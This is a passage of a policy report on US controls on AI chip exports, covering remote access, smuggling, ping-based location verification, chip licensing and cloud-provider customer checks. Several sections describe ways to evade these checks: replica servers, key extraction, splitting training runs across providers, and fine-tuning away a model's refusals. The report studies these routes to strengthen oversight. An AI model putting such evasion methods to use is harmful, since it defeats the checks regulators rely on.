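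The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. There are more than 20 such countries, including Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule applies according to where the ultimate parent company is located, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau reviews applications case by case.

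Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the cutoff as 12,000,000 TPP. The rule regulates chips by their end use, rather than defining renting as an export, and treats a change of use as a transfer. A Malaysian data centre that bought its chips for local banks would therefore need a licence before serving Chinese companies above the cutoff, even if it bought the chips second-hand.

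Operators must add together the compute in "linked" data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. An operator can't split 1,500 H100s between three connected buildings and count each separately. On a plain reading, though, a Chinese developer could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. These chips would work well enough for separate experiments or for serving customers. They would be of little use for one large training run, because the chips would have to exchange results constantly and connecting the sites would make them linked.

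In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. An exporter therefore takes a risk if it never asks a buyer about the buyer's customers. The rule also requires checks on direct and indirect ownership. But if a front company deceives a careful exporter with convincing papers, the chips will still reach the forbidden customer, and the exporter may have done nothing wrong.

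Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the cutoff have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also warn that the Bureau has made contestable claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements, so the 2009 opinion may not fully protect operators who relied on it. Commercial recommender systems, which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, are exempt.

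The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, however the chips will be used, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt if the seller files reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

Finally, the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. This removes little practical protection, because the government never enforced the control. It also would not have covered open-weight models, and anyone who stole a closed model would have been unlikely to apply for an export licence. But an American company that wants to send a closed model's parameters to a data centre abroad no longer faces the prospect of a licence requirement designed for such transfers.

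### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,800 gives about 760 chips. Together they can in theory perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If a developer achieves 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is

7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one forty-third of the American thresholds. A developer that could train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would get up to twice as many operations from the same TPP. The cutoff limits computing speed but not training time, so a developer can also do more computation by training for longer.

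| Job | Compute in FLOP | Time on 12,000,000 TPP at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's RLHF | 5 × 10^21 | About 5 hours |
| GPT-3's pretraining | 3 × 10^23 | About 12 days |
| A model at the EU threshold | 10^25 | Just over a year |
| Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 4 years |
| Grok 4's post-training, as Ord estimates it | 10^26 | Nearly 11 years |

So the cutoff prevents a Chinese company from training a frontier model in one foreign data centre in any useful time without a licence. It still allows plenty of fine-tuning, including the small amount needed to remove a model's refusals.

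The number of chips needed to serve a model depends on how many people use it. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token. Serving usually achieves a smaller share of a chip's top speed than training does. Assuming 10%, 760 H100s would generate about 8 billion tokens a day. That would give each of the more than 200 million daily users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao about 40 tokens a day, or perhaps two sentences. An influence operation with the same chips could generate 80 million posts of 100 tokens each day, far more than it could plausibly find accounts to publish from.

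In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026), an economist describes the cutoff as low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. Power figures support this. With their servers and cooling, 760 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, while data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, had 900 megawatts of computing equipment online in 2025.

### How many chips got through

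The Johor figure comes from *中国AI大迁徙* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The article also gives an estimate that Chinese companies could remotely use the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, some 1,300 times the new cutoff, with roughly three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. The estimate is rough, but renting would be a minor loophole only if it were far too high.

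In an early case in March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 60 hard disks holding 80 terabytes of data, because their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers in Malaysia. At the usual eight chips a server, that is about 2,400 chips, or about three times the new cutoff if they were H100s. Later customers worked over the network instead. People in the industry told the magazine *Caijing*, whose article Wallstreetcn republished, that many Chinese companies had settled on training abroad and running inference at home.

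Smuggling is harder to measure because the evidence comes mostly from people who were caught, so the known cases give a minimum but little indication of the total. Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used shell companies and false paperwork to move Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $300 million would buy 10,000 H100s.

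Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rented computing power to Chinese customers. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed charges alleging that a Chinese electronics executive worked on Megaspeed's behalf to divert Nvidia servers to China (PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026)). The alleged scheme used replica servers to satisfy US inspectors after the real machines had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. If the allegations are true, inspectors who visited a site and counted the servers would not have detected the diversion. This helps to explain Congress's interest in location verification, as in the proposed Chip Security Act.

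The authorities also moved slowly. According to the government's account in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. But Commerce did not add Megaspeed and six affiliates to its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence, until November 2026. The listing may have left a loophole for less powerful chips (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China.

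Despite renting and smuggling, Chinese developers have been short of compute. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them. Demand for Doubao has taken chips away from training, which 虎嗅网 links to slower releases of flagship models and higher API prices. Moonshot reportedly withdrew from a $150 million lease of Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia, and lenders froze loans to some Southeast Asian projects. These are better signs that the controls are having an effect than anything in the US government's statements, although a popular product can run out of chips anywhere and the new rule has been in force for only a few weeks.

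### Time and leverage

Supporters of the controls want to slow Chinese developers enough for the United States to keep its lead. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, described the November rule in these terms in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models, but it may not be good evidence against the controls. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot trained it on Nvidia chips in Thailand, it shows how much developers gained from the loophole but not what they could have done without it. The next large models that Chinese companies train entirely at home will be a better test of the controls.

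The January 2026 decision on H200s weakens this argument more than K3 does. With a licence, a Chinese company may be able to buy H200s for use in Shanghai, even though it can no longer rent them in quantity in Johor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that the H200 sales help China to develop better frontier models. The institute also calls remote access a path of least resistance around the chip controls. The government closed that route in November 2026 but left direct purchase partly open.

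Supporters can answer that case-by-case licensing gives the government leverage, because it can grant or refuse access as circumstances change and ask for something in return. The United States bargains from a strong position, since it hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). But leverage can also work against enforcement. If Trump's explanation of the Megaspeed delay is correct, concern for the relationship with China kept the government from using a control it already had.

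### Substitution, lost sales and strained partners

The most serious objection is that restrictions push China to replace American chips. The controls were meant to hold Chinese factories at the less advanced 14 or 16 nanometres, but in September 2023, less than a year after the first controls, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has since post-trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to 虎嗅网. This suggests that Chinese companies can align or misalign a very large model without Nvidia chips.

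The reply is that Chinese companies would hardly have gone to such trouble to rent Nvidia chips abroad if domestic chips had been good and plentiful enough, and that post-training on 1,000 chips is a much smaller job than pretraining a frontier model. This is persuasive about the present, but the new rule gives Chinese companies a stronger reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips. The more they adapt it, the less being refused Nvidia chips in the future will hurt them.

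American industry is more concerned about lost sales. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, accepts in *AI Export Controls* that two congressional bills to extend export controls would probably hinder foreign adversaries, but expects them to limit innovation in the United States as well. One of the bills, the Remote Access Security Act, would bring remote access under export law. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 to 22 in January 2026, and it is still before the Senate. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* describes its terms.

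Nvidia's sales through Southeast Asia are substantial. It invoices about 22% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, though more than 99% of that equipment goes elsewhere. Much of this business can continue because US-owned buyers are exempt from the requirement for the five countries. The largest American technology companies will also spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. While demand is that strong, Nvidia can probably sell most of the affected chips to other buyers. The objection will be stronger if the boom ends.

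The harm to partner countries is harder to dismiss. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil are not under US arms embargoes, yet their companies now need permission to receive advanced chips that American companies in the same countries can receive without it. Garcia Herrero expects Southeast Asian data centres and their lenders to lose business along with the Chinese tenants. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States about $178 million over its lifetime, and a slow licence could presumably cause similar losses in Malaysia.

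The US government responds that diversion through the region was a real problem. Singapore evidently took it seriously too, since it investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers bound for Malaysia. That justifies closer checks but does not fully justify exempting companies with American parents. The exemption favours the US cloud companies that already hold most of the world's AI compute and gives partner governments a reason to welcome Chinese suppliers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. A government that follows their advice will need willing partners in some of the places where the November rule has made American chips harder to get.

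### Customers the controls do not reach

The Bureau lists coordinated cyber-espionage, weaponised disinformation and better weapons of mass destruction among the threats that justify the rule. A hostile government with thousands of chips could train models for such purposes, and limiting its supply of chips may delay it. Most of the misuse that Goldstein and colleagues describe needs much less computing power. A propagandist can open an account with an American chatbot or run an open-weight model on a few chips, both of which require far less than 12,000,000 TPP.

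The controls also do not apply to someone in the United States who rents eight H100s, removes an open model's refusals and uses it for fraud. They generally do not apply to a criminal in Germany or Japan who rents from a local data centre either. Where the November rule does require a data centre to investigate its customers, the investigation mainly covers who owns them and how much compute they use. A customer with acceptable owners can pass that check regardless of what it intends to do with the chips.

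## Verifying where chips are and what they are used for

An export licence records a chip's intended destination. Officials rely mostly on the seller's paperwork and an occasional visit to find out where the chip went, and in the Megaspeed case smugglers allegedly used replica servers to deceive the visitors. Location verification means checking by technical or physical means that a chip is where its owner says it is.

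*US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that US investigators hid tracking devices in the packaging of some shipments, and sometimes inside Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. This crude form of location verification can expose a smuggling route, but it is better suited to monitoring a few suspect shipments than every chip sold abroad.

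### How a ping limits distance

Satellite positioning is a poor way to track chips. GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre, and a smuggler can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The main alternative is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message, or ping:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
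2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip. Because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
4. The landmark measures the time between sending the number and receiving the answer, and converts it into a maximum distance.

If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *d* obeys

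*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and equipment needs time to respond. These delays, and any the owner adds, can make a chip look farther away than it is but not closer, because an answer cannot arrive sooner than the signal can travel.

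Suppose a chip is meant to be in Johor and the landmark is in Singapore. If the chip is in Johor, it can reply within a few milliseconds. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also explains the method using a chip destined for Malaysia.

A careful regulator would allow for faster connections. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second, so the 10-millisecond limit would correspond to a distance of 1,500 km. That still rules out Hainan, but it no longer rules out the southern tip of Myanmar, about 1,100 km from Singapore. Myanmar is also under a US arms embargo. More landmarks in other directions would narrow down the location, since the chip has to be where all the circles overlap.

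*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that this method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. It could run as software. IAPS estimated that setting up such a system and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million, and suggested combining it with a central register of chips.

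Smugglers cannot beat the timing, so they would try to copy the key out of a chip. A cheap computer in Johor could then answer while the chip itself worked in Shenzhen. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The landmark would get no answer, but a broken or stored chip would not answer either, so somebody would have to check in person. Replica servers like those in the Megaspeed allegations would at least fail the test, because they would not contain the right keys.

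### Pings and inspections

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rates pings as more robust than other electronic ways of locating a chip, inventory software, video inspections and inspections in which the owner mails the chip to an inspector. The study considers pings and physical inspections the most feasible methods. Pings cost less than inspections and scale better to large numbers of chips.

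If Johor's 900 megawatts of computing equipment consisted entirely of H100s, at about 760 to a megawatt, it would contain some 680,000 chips. An inspector who checked one every 30 seconds would need 5,700 hours, or about three working years, to check them all.

Inspectors can avoid most of that work by sampling. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, because 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95. But if only one chip in a thousand is missing, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks. In Johor, one in a thousand would be 680 chips, nearly as many as a data centre can offer Chinese companies without a licence under the November rule. Sampling works only if the inspectors choose the chips and check something harder to copy than a label.

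CSET recommends a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The Bureau of Industry and Security would first let companies try different methods, and after a testing period it could require the best ones. One body, which could be the Bureau, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would track where each chip should be, however often it changed hands. A third party certified by the Bureau would run the landmark and reporting servers. Using a third party for this is sensible because chip sellers have a financial reason not to find out that their customers are smugglers.

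CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which is less optimistic than IAPS's estimate. IAPS estimated the cost of the software method alone, whereas CSET's system also needs people to investigate what the software finds. CSET expects the system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds significant shortcomings that limit the system's net value, and says the policy debate has given them too little attention.

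Despite those shortcomings, pings could be useful for deciding which of several hundred data centres to visit first, even with many false alarms, though they would be inadequate as proof that no chip has reached China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly argues that a check can be worth having if it makes evasion costlier. It also notes that the Bureau has no system for accrediting outside auditors, so the trusted third party in CSET's plan would need an institution that does not yet exist.

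### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of verification. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts, and Representative Bill Huizenga sponsored it in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

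Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the annual defence bill in June. It would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that a company exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The department could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable entity that all the chips are accounted for, on condition that a US company or subsidiary shows that it keeps secure control of them;
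- pings from a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware (the low-level code built into a device);
- another method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

These options differ greatly in strictness, and the department may vary the requirement by region and by company. An American cloud company could therefore vouch for its own chips in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor might have to accept pings or auditors. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator might have time to move the evidence. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point follows from the wording, and the alleged use of replicas makes it a practical concern.

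The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law:

| Step in the June 2026 version | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms and their costs | 210 days |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days |
| Final rule, and mechanisms required on exported chips | 1 year |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years |
| Last date for requiring stronger mechanisms, if the department wants them | 2 years after the assessment |

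The May 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the basic mechanisms, according to Rehman. Other terms have softened too. The March text that Rehman quotes required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", whereas Huizenga's June text requires them only as far as they fit the department's own recommendations. The March text also said the final rule must make companies report when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's status, whereas the June text says the rule "may" do so. Without those reports, the department could have a verification system and still lack a list of missing chips.

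The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, disputes that the mandates may be infeasible. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not answer the magazine's questions.

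Foster's account is second-hand and comes from a supporter of the bill, but it fits with Nvidia's statement, reported by Transformer, that its chips can already gather the necessary data. The association's word "untested" is easier to defend. A company may be able to make its own chips answer pings without knowing how often the system would raise false alarms across thousands of networks run by other people.

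The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version of the bill would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mostly to pay the equivalent of ten full-time staff. That figure does not measure the cost to industry. The office does not count new conditions on export licences as a mandate on companies, because nobody has a right to a licence. It does count the duty of unlicensed companies to supply information, which it expects to cost less than $214 million a year.

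On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiators' final text of the defence bill. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) also describe new duties on businesses to track their chips, and report that the House could vote that week. The act was not yet law at that point, and its terms may differ from the June version.

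### Licences that expire on the chip

Pings can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but they don't stop it from working. Some researchers would also build the export licence into the chip. In the usual design, called offline licensing, a regulator issues a signed digital permit for one chip and a fixed amount of use. The chip checks the signature and tracks its use. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner gets another permit.

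An H100 running at its theoretical top speed performs about 7.7 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a permit for that amount would last an honest buyer at least three months. If a smuggler stole the chip after half the permitted operations had been used, it would stop working once the other half ran out. Unlike a ping, this method needs no network connection, so the smuggler couldn't evade the limit by disconnecting the chip.

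James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design for Offline Licensing* (2024) proposes delivering this as a firmware update. The chip would have to accept only genuine firmware, block downgrades to older versions, and have protected memory for the counter. These are common security features, and public documents suggested that the H100 had all three. Petrie concedes that someone with physical access could defeat the scheme, but thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

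Intel has sold ordinary server processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a licence, which is the closest this idea has come to a product. For controlling AI exports, it still exists only as a design. Huizenga's version of the bill would not speed up its development, because it states that nothing in it directs the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or changes to hardware.

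In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple make a more ambitious proposal to place a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. This guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip and enforce rules that its operators could later update. For example, the rules might cap the size of a training run or allow a model to run only after it had passed certain tests. Anyone could inspect the design, so a buyer in another country would not have to trust the manufacturer's account of what it does.

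Secure processors and tamper-resistant enclosures are already sold separately, but the system combining them is still a proposal. It is much harder to build than a ping because it has to analyze enough of the computation to determine whether a rule applies. Its main political problem is that it can enforce any rule, which will worry buyers who don't know which rules will come next. There is also no technical way to decide who may change the rules.

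### Telling training from inference

A location check does not show whether a chip is training a model or running one for users, which is called inference. During training, large numbers of chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters. During inference, the parameters stay fixed, chips work in smaller groups, and most of the data leaving the building is answers to users. In principle, network traffic and power use could therefore help a monitor distinguish the two without reading anybody's data. Cloud companies already have rougher records of this kind for billing.

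Traffic patterns are only circumstantial evidence, and an operator could disguise them by accepting some loss of speed. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a stricter method. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model parameters in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors then read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which run produced each one. They can check the answer by repeating a short stretch of that run and comparing the resulting parameters. Fingerprints from a secret run would not match any transcript.

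Repeating 1% of a run takes about 1% of its compute, so the check is practical even for a large model. But it is intrusive, because the inspectors need a secure place to work with the developer's data and parameters. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested ways of checking such transcripts on small language models in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). Transcript checking is still a research prototype, and nobody has shown that it works on a frontier model whose developer is trying to cheat.

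Reinforcement learning, including RLHF, alternates between generating answers and updating parameters, which blurs the distinction between inference and training that these methods depend on. A monitor that detects mostly inference could miss the updates in between. An operator could also claim that a post-training cluster was only serving customers.

Small jobs are even harder to find. One server with eight H100s, running at 40% of top speed, could match the computation used for all of InstructGPT's RLHF in about 19 days. A verification scheme designed to find secret frontier training would have to monitor individual servers to detect a job this small.

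### Keys, privacy and trust

All the electronic methods assume that a chip's owner cannot extract the secrets stored on it. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the security firm Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail that casts doubt on this assumption. They attached equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are running in a protected state. They then used these keys to undermine the protection for Nvidia chips in the same server. They did not extract a key from the Nvidia chip itself, but a smuggler has a motive to try and months of physical access to the chip.

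A smuggler would have to repeat the attack on every chip, which adds cost and requires skilled people who might reveal the operation. This protects location pings as long as each chip has its own key and inspectors follow up. It protects expiring licences less well, because anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences for every chip.

Verification could also introduce vulnerabilities. Critics of the Chip Security Act have compared location software to spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, replies that the software would show only a chip's approximate region and could not access models, data or computations. It adds that operators already collect more revealing information, such as each chip's power use and temperature.

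That answer is good for the ping itself but weaker for the record that Huizenga's version lets the department keep of each exported chip's location and current user. Competitors could learn from such a record who was expanding, and a hostile state could learn which buildings to attack. The answer does not apply to workload checks at all, because their purpose is to find out what a chip is computing.

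Foreign buyers may still doubt the assurances. heise online's *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers* notes that the reported trackers lent some support to China's earlier suspicions about American hardware. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the Chip Security Act and two related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The act's clause on kill switches will not reassure everyone, because it does not forbid them and only states that the act does not direct the department to require them.

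Under the June version, the department may recommend looser export rules for chips that carry the mechanisms, so a data centre in Thailand might accept pings in exchange for faster delivery. The department could also waive the requirements if they hurt American competitiveness too much while foreign chips without such controls were plentiful. Offering looser rules gives partner countries a reason to accept tracking, and it seems likely to work as long as Nvidia's chips are clearly better than Huawei's. Buyers in China who can get a comparable domestic chip will have little reason to accept tracking.

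### Chips already abroad

The requirement would apply to chips that companies export or transfer after the rule takes effect. Millions of older chips are already in use. A software update can add pings to some of them, and Petrie thought it could add expiring licences too, but a smuggler with a working H100 has no reason to install it.

Supporters can fairly reply that older chips will matter less each year. If the world's stock of AI compute doubles annually, the chips in use when the rule begins will make up half of it after one year and an eighth after three, even if none break. That decline may be fast enough for a government trying to stop a rival from training the next frontier model, but fraud and influence operations can run on old chips.

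Some chips would go untracked because no American company designed them. CSIS cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The June version exempts manufacturers unless they also design the chips, so in a case like that the smuggler would be responsible for installing the tracking mechanism.

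## Customer checks, records and shut-off by cloud providers

A cloud company knows where its chips are, who has rented them and for how long, and it can cut a customer off. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that governments enforce AI rules through these companies, much as they already make banks look for money laundering and airlines check passengers' identities. The proposal covers compute providers, meaning companies that rent out data-centre computing power, and concentrates on the few customers who rent enough to train or run a frontier model.

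### Four roles for a compute provider

| Role | Data that go in | What the provider does | What a government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Access logs, network traffic, condition of hardware and firmware | Guards the site, separates customers from each other, blocks intruders | Evidence that the provider meets a security standard, if the law sets one |
| Keeping records | Identity, payment details, hardware rented, hours of use | Stores and protects the records | Anonymous totals; details of one customer on legal demand |
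| Verifying customers | The same records, power use, internal traffic, the customer's statement of purpose | Compares the statement with what the hardware did | A report if they don't match, or on every training run above a threshold |
| Enforcing rules | Results of these checks, government orders, police intelligence | Slows, limits or ends access | Notice of the violation and of the provider's response |

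Security helps prevent misuse because anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. Heim and colleagues think a careful provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Providers can't secure a model alone because customers manage their own staff and passwords.

Record keeping is the easiest role, because providers already collect most of the data for billing and fraud detection. Most records would stay with the provider until an investigator had legal grounds to ask for them. Verification takes more work. If a developer says it trained five small models rather than one large model that it would have had to report, the provider checks whether the usage fits that claim.

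Cloud providers can easily suspend an account, as they already do when customers don't pay, but blocking a particular model is much harder. A provider generally can't find every copy of a banned model on its machines without reading its customers' code or data, which its contracts normally prohibit.

### What the bill reveals

A provider can use a customer's bill alone to estimate the most computation that customer could have done, with the same chip-hours calculation that developers use for their own training runs. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s running at 34% of top speed. Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 on the same assumptions, but on either figure very few customers reach the threshold, and the provider can ignore the rest.

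A customer's bill does not show how they divided up that computation. A company with 40,000 chips might have trained one very large model, trained twenty smaller ones or answered questions from the public. The provider can tell these apart by network traffic and power use, which differ between training and inference. It often already measures both to keep its machines working.

Suppose two customers each rent 40,000 chips for three months and pay the same. The first keeps its chips at a nearly constant load and exchanges little data with the internet, so it is probably training a large model. The second customer's load rises in the day and falls at night, so it is probably serving a model to users.

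Heim and colleagues suggest that providers collect labelled examples of both kinds of work on each large hardware configuration they sell, then set thresholds or train a classifier. Customers would declare what they planned to do, and staff would investigate when the classifier's result contradicted the declaration or was inconclusive. Six interviews with commercial providers indicated that many already collect the necessary measurements.

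The experimental evidence is encouraging but comes from easier conditions than cloud providers would face. Classifiers trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing centre distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Recognising a frontier training run is a somewhat different task. Researchers had also run most of the labelled jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware, so real customers' work would be messier. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent company to a regulator.

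### Where the records fall short

A developer can divide a training run between cloud providers without connecting their data centres, by training for a month with one, saving the model and continuing with another. At two bytes a parameter, a saved copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B is 810 gigabytes, which takes about eleven minutes to copy over a link of 10 gigabits a second. Including the extra working data needed to continue training, the transfer should take less than two hours.

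Heim and colleagues reply that a next-generation model typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last one. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to split the work among more than ten large providers to keep each share below it. This obstacle remains only while the threshold stays close to the frontier. A developer planning a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP needs just two providers to stay under 10^26 at each. They also propose a better defence, which is to monitor the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer who rents 38,000 H100s for one month has used only a third of the threshold amount but has a cluster that could reach it. Providers could also compare records, but that would reveal commercial secrets to competitors and might break antitrust law.

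Mixed workloads also make it hard for a provider to tell how much computation is used for training. A company may serve users by day and train at night on the same chips, or run reinforcement learning, which looks like a mixture of the two. The provider can count all the computation as training, which gives a safe upper limit but could flag a large chatbot service as a suspected training run. Alternatively, it can rely on the customer's declaration, which is least reliable in the most important cases, where the customer wants to hide training.

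Disguising a training run that costs tens of millions of dollars, for example by leaving chips partly idle, would waste a lot of money, but a government-backed developer might accept that. Even honest developers change their methods over time, so providers would have to keep retraining their classifiers.

None of this provides independent oversight of companies that use their own data centres, such as Google and Meta, because they would be checking themselves. A milder form of the problem arises when a cloud company has invested in its customer, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft have in Anthropic. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps licences for the providers. These ideas are sensible, but they require a regulator with its own technical staff, and the scheme was supposed to spare the government much of that work.

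### A customer check from start to finish

Know your customer, or KYC, is the duty to establish who a customer is and who controls it. Banks have done this for decades. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapt it to companies that rent out enough chips to pass a compute threshold. Suppose a firm registered in Dublin asks for 40,000 H100s. A full check would go roughly like this:

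1. At sign-up, the firm gives its legal name, address, tax number and bank details, and its representative shows an identity document. The provider compares these with company registers and with the location from which the representative connects.
2. The size of the order triggers a closer check. An order for eight chips would normally stop at the first step.
3. The provider looks for the beneficial owner, the person or organisation that ultimately owns or controls the firm. If a holding company in Cyprus owns the Dublin firm, the provider has to find out who owns the holding company. It checks every name against sanctions and export-control lists. For a risky customer it may commission an intelligence report, as banks sometimes do.
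4. The firm declares what it will do with the chips and shows any permit or government notification that the law requires.
5. After granting access, the provider compares actual use with the declaration. It repeats the ownership check if the firm changes hands.
6. If something doesn't fit, the provider asks for an explanation. It can then limit the account, report the firm or shut it off.

The ownership check is the hardest. Names, addresses and internet locations are easy to fake, and AI has made convincing forged identity documents cheaper. A provider can afford to thoroughly investigate a dozen customers who each spend a hundred million dollars, but not everyone who rents a server.

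### The American proposal of January 2024

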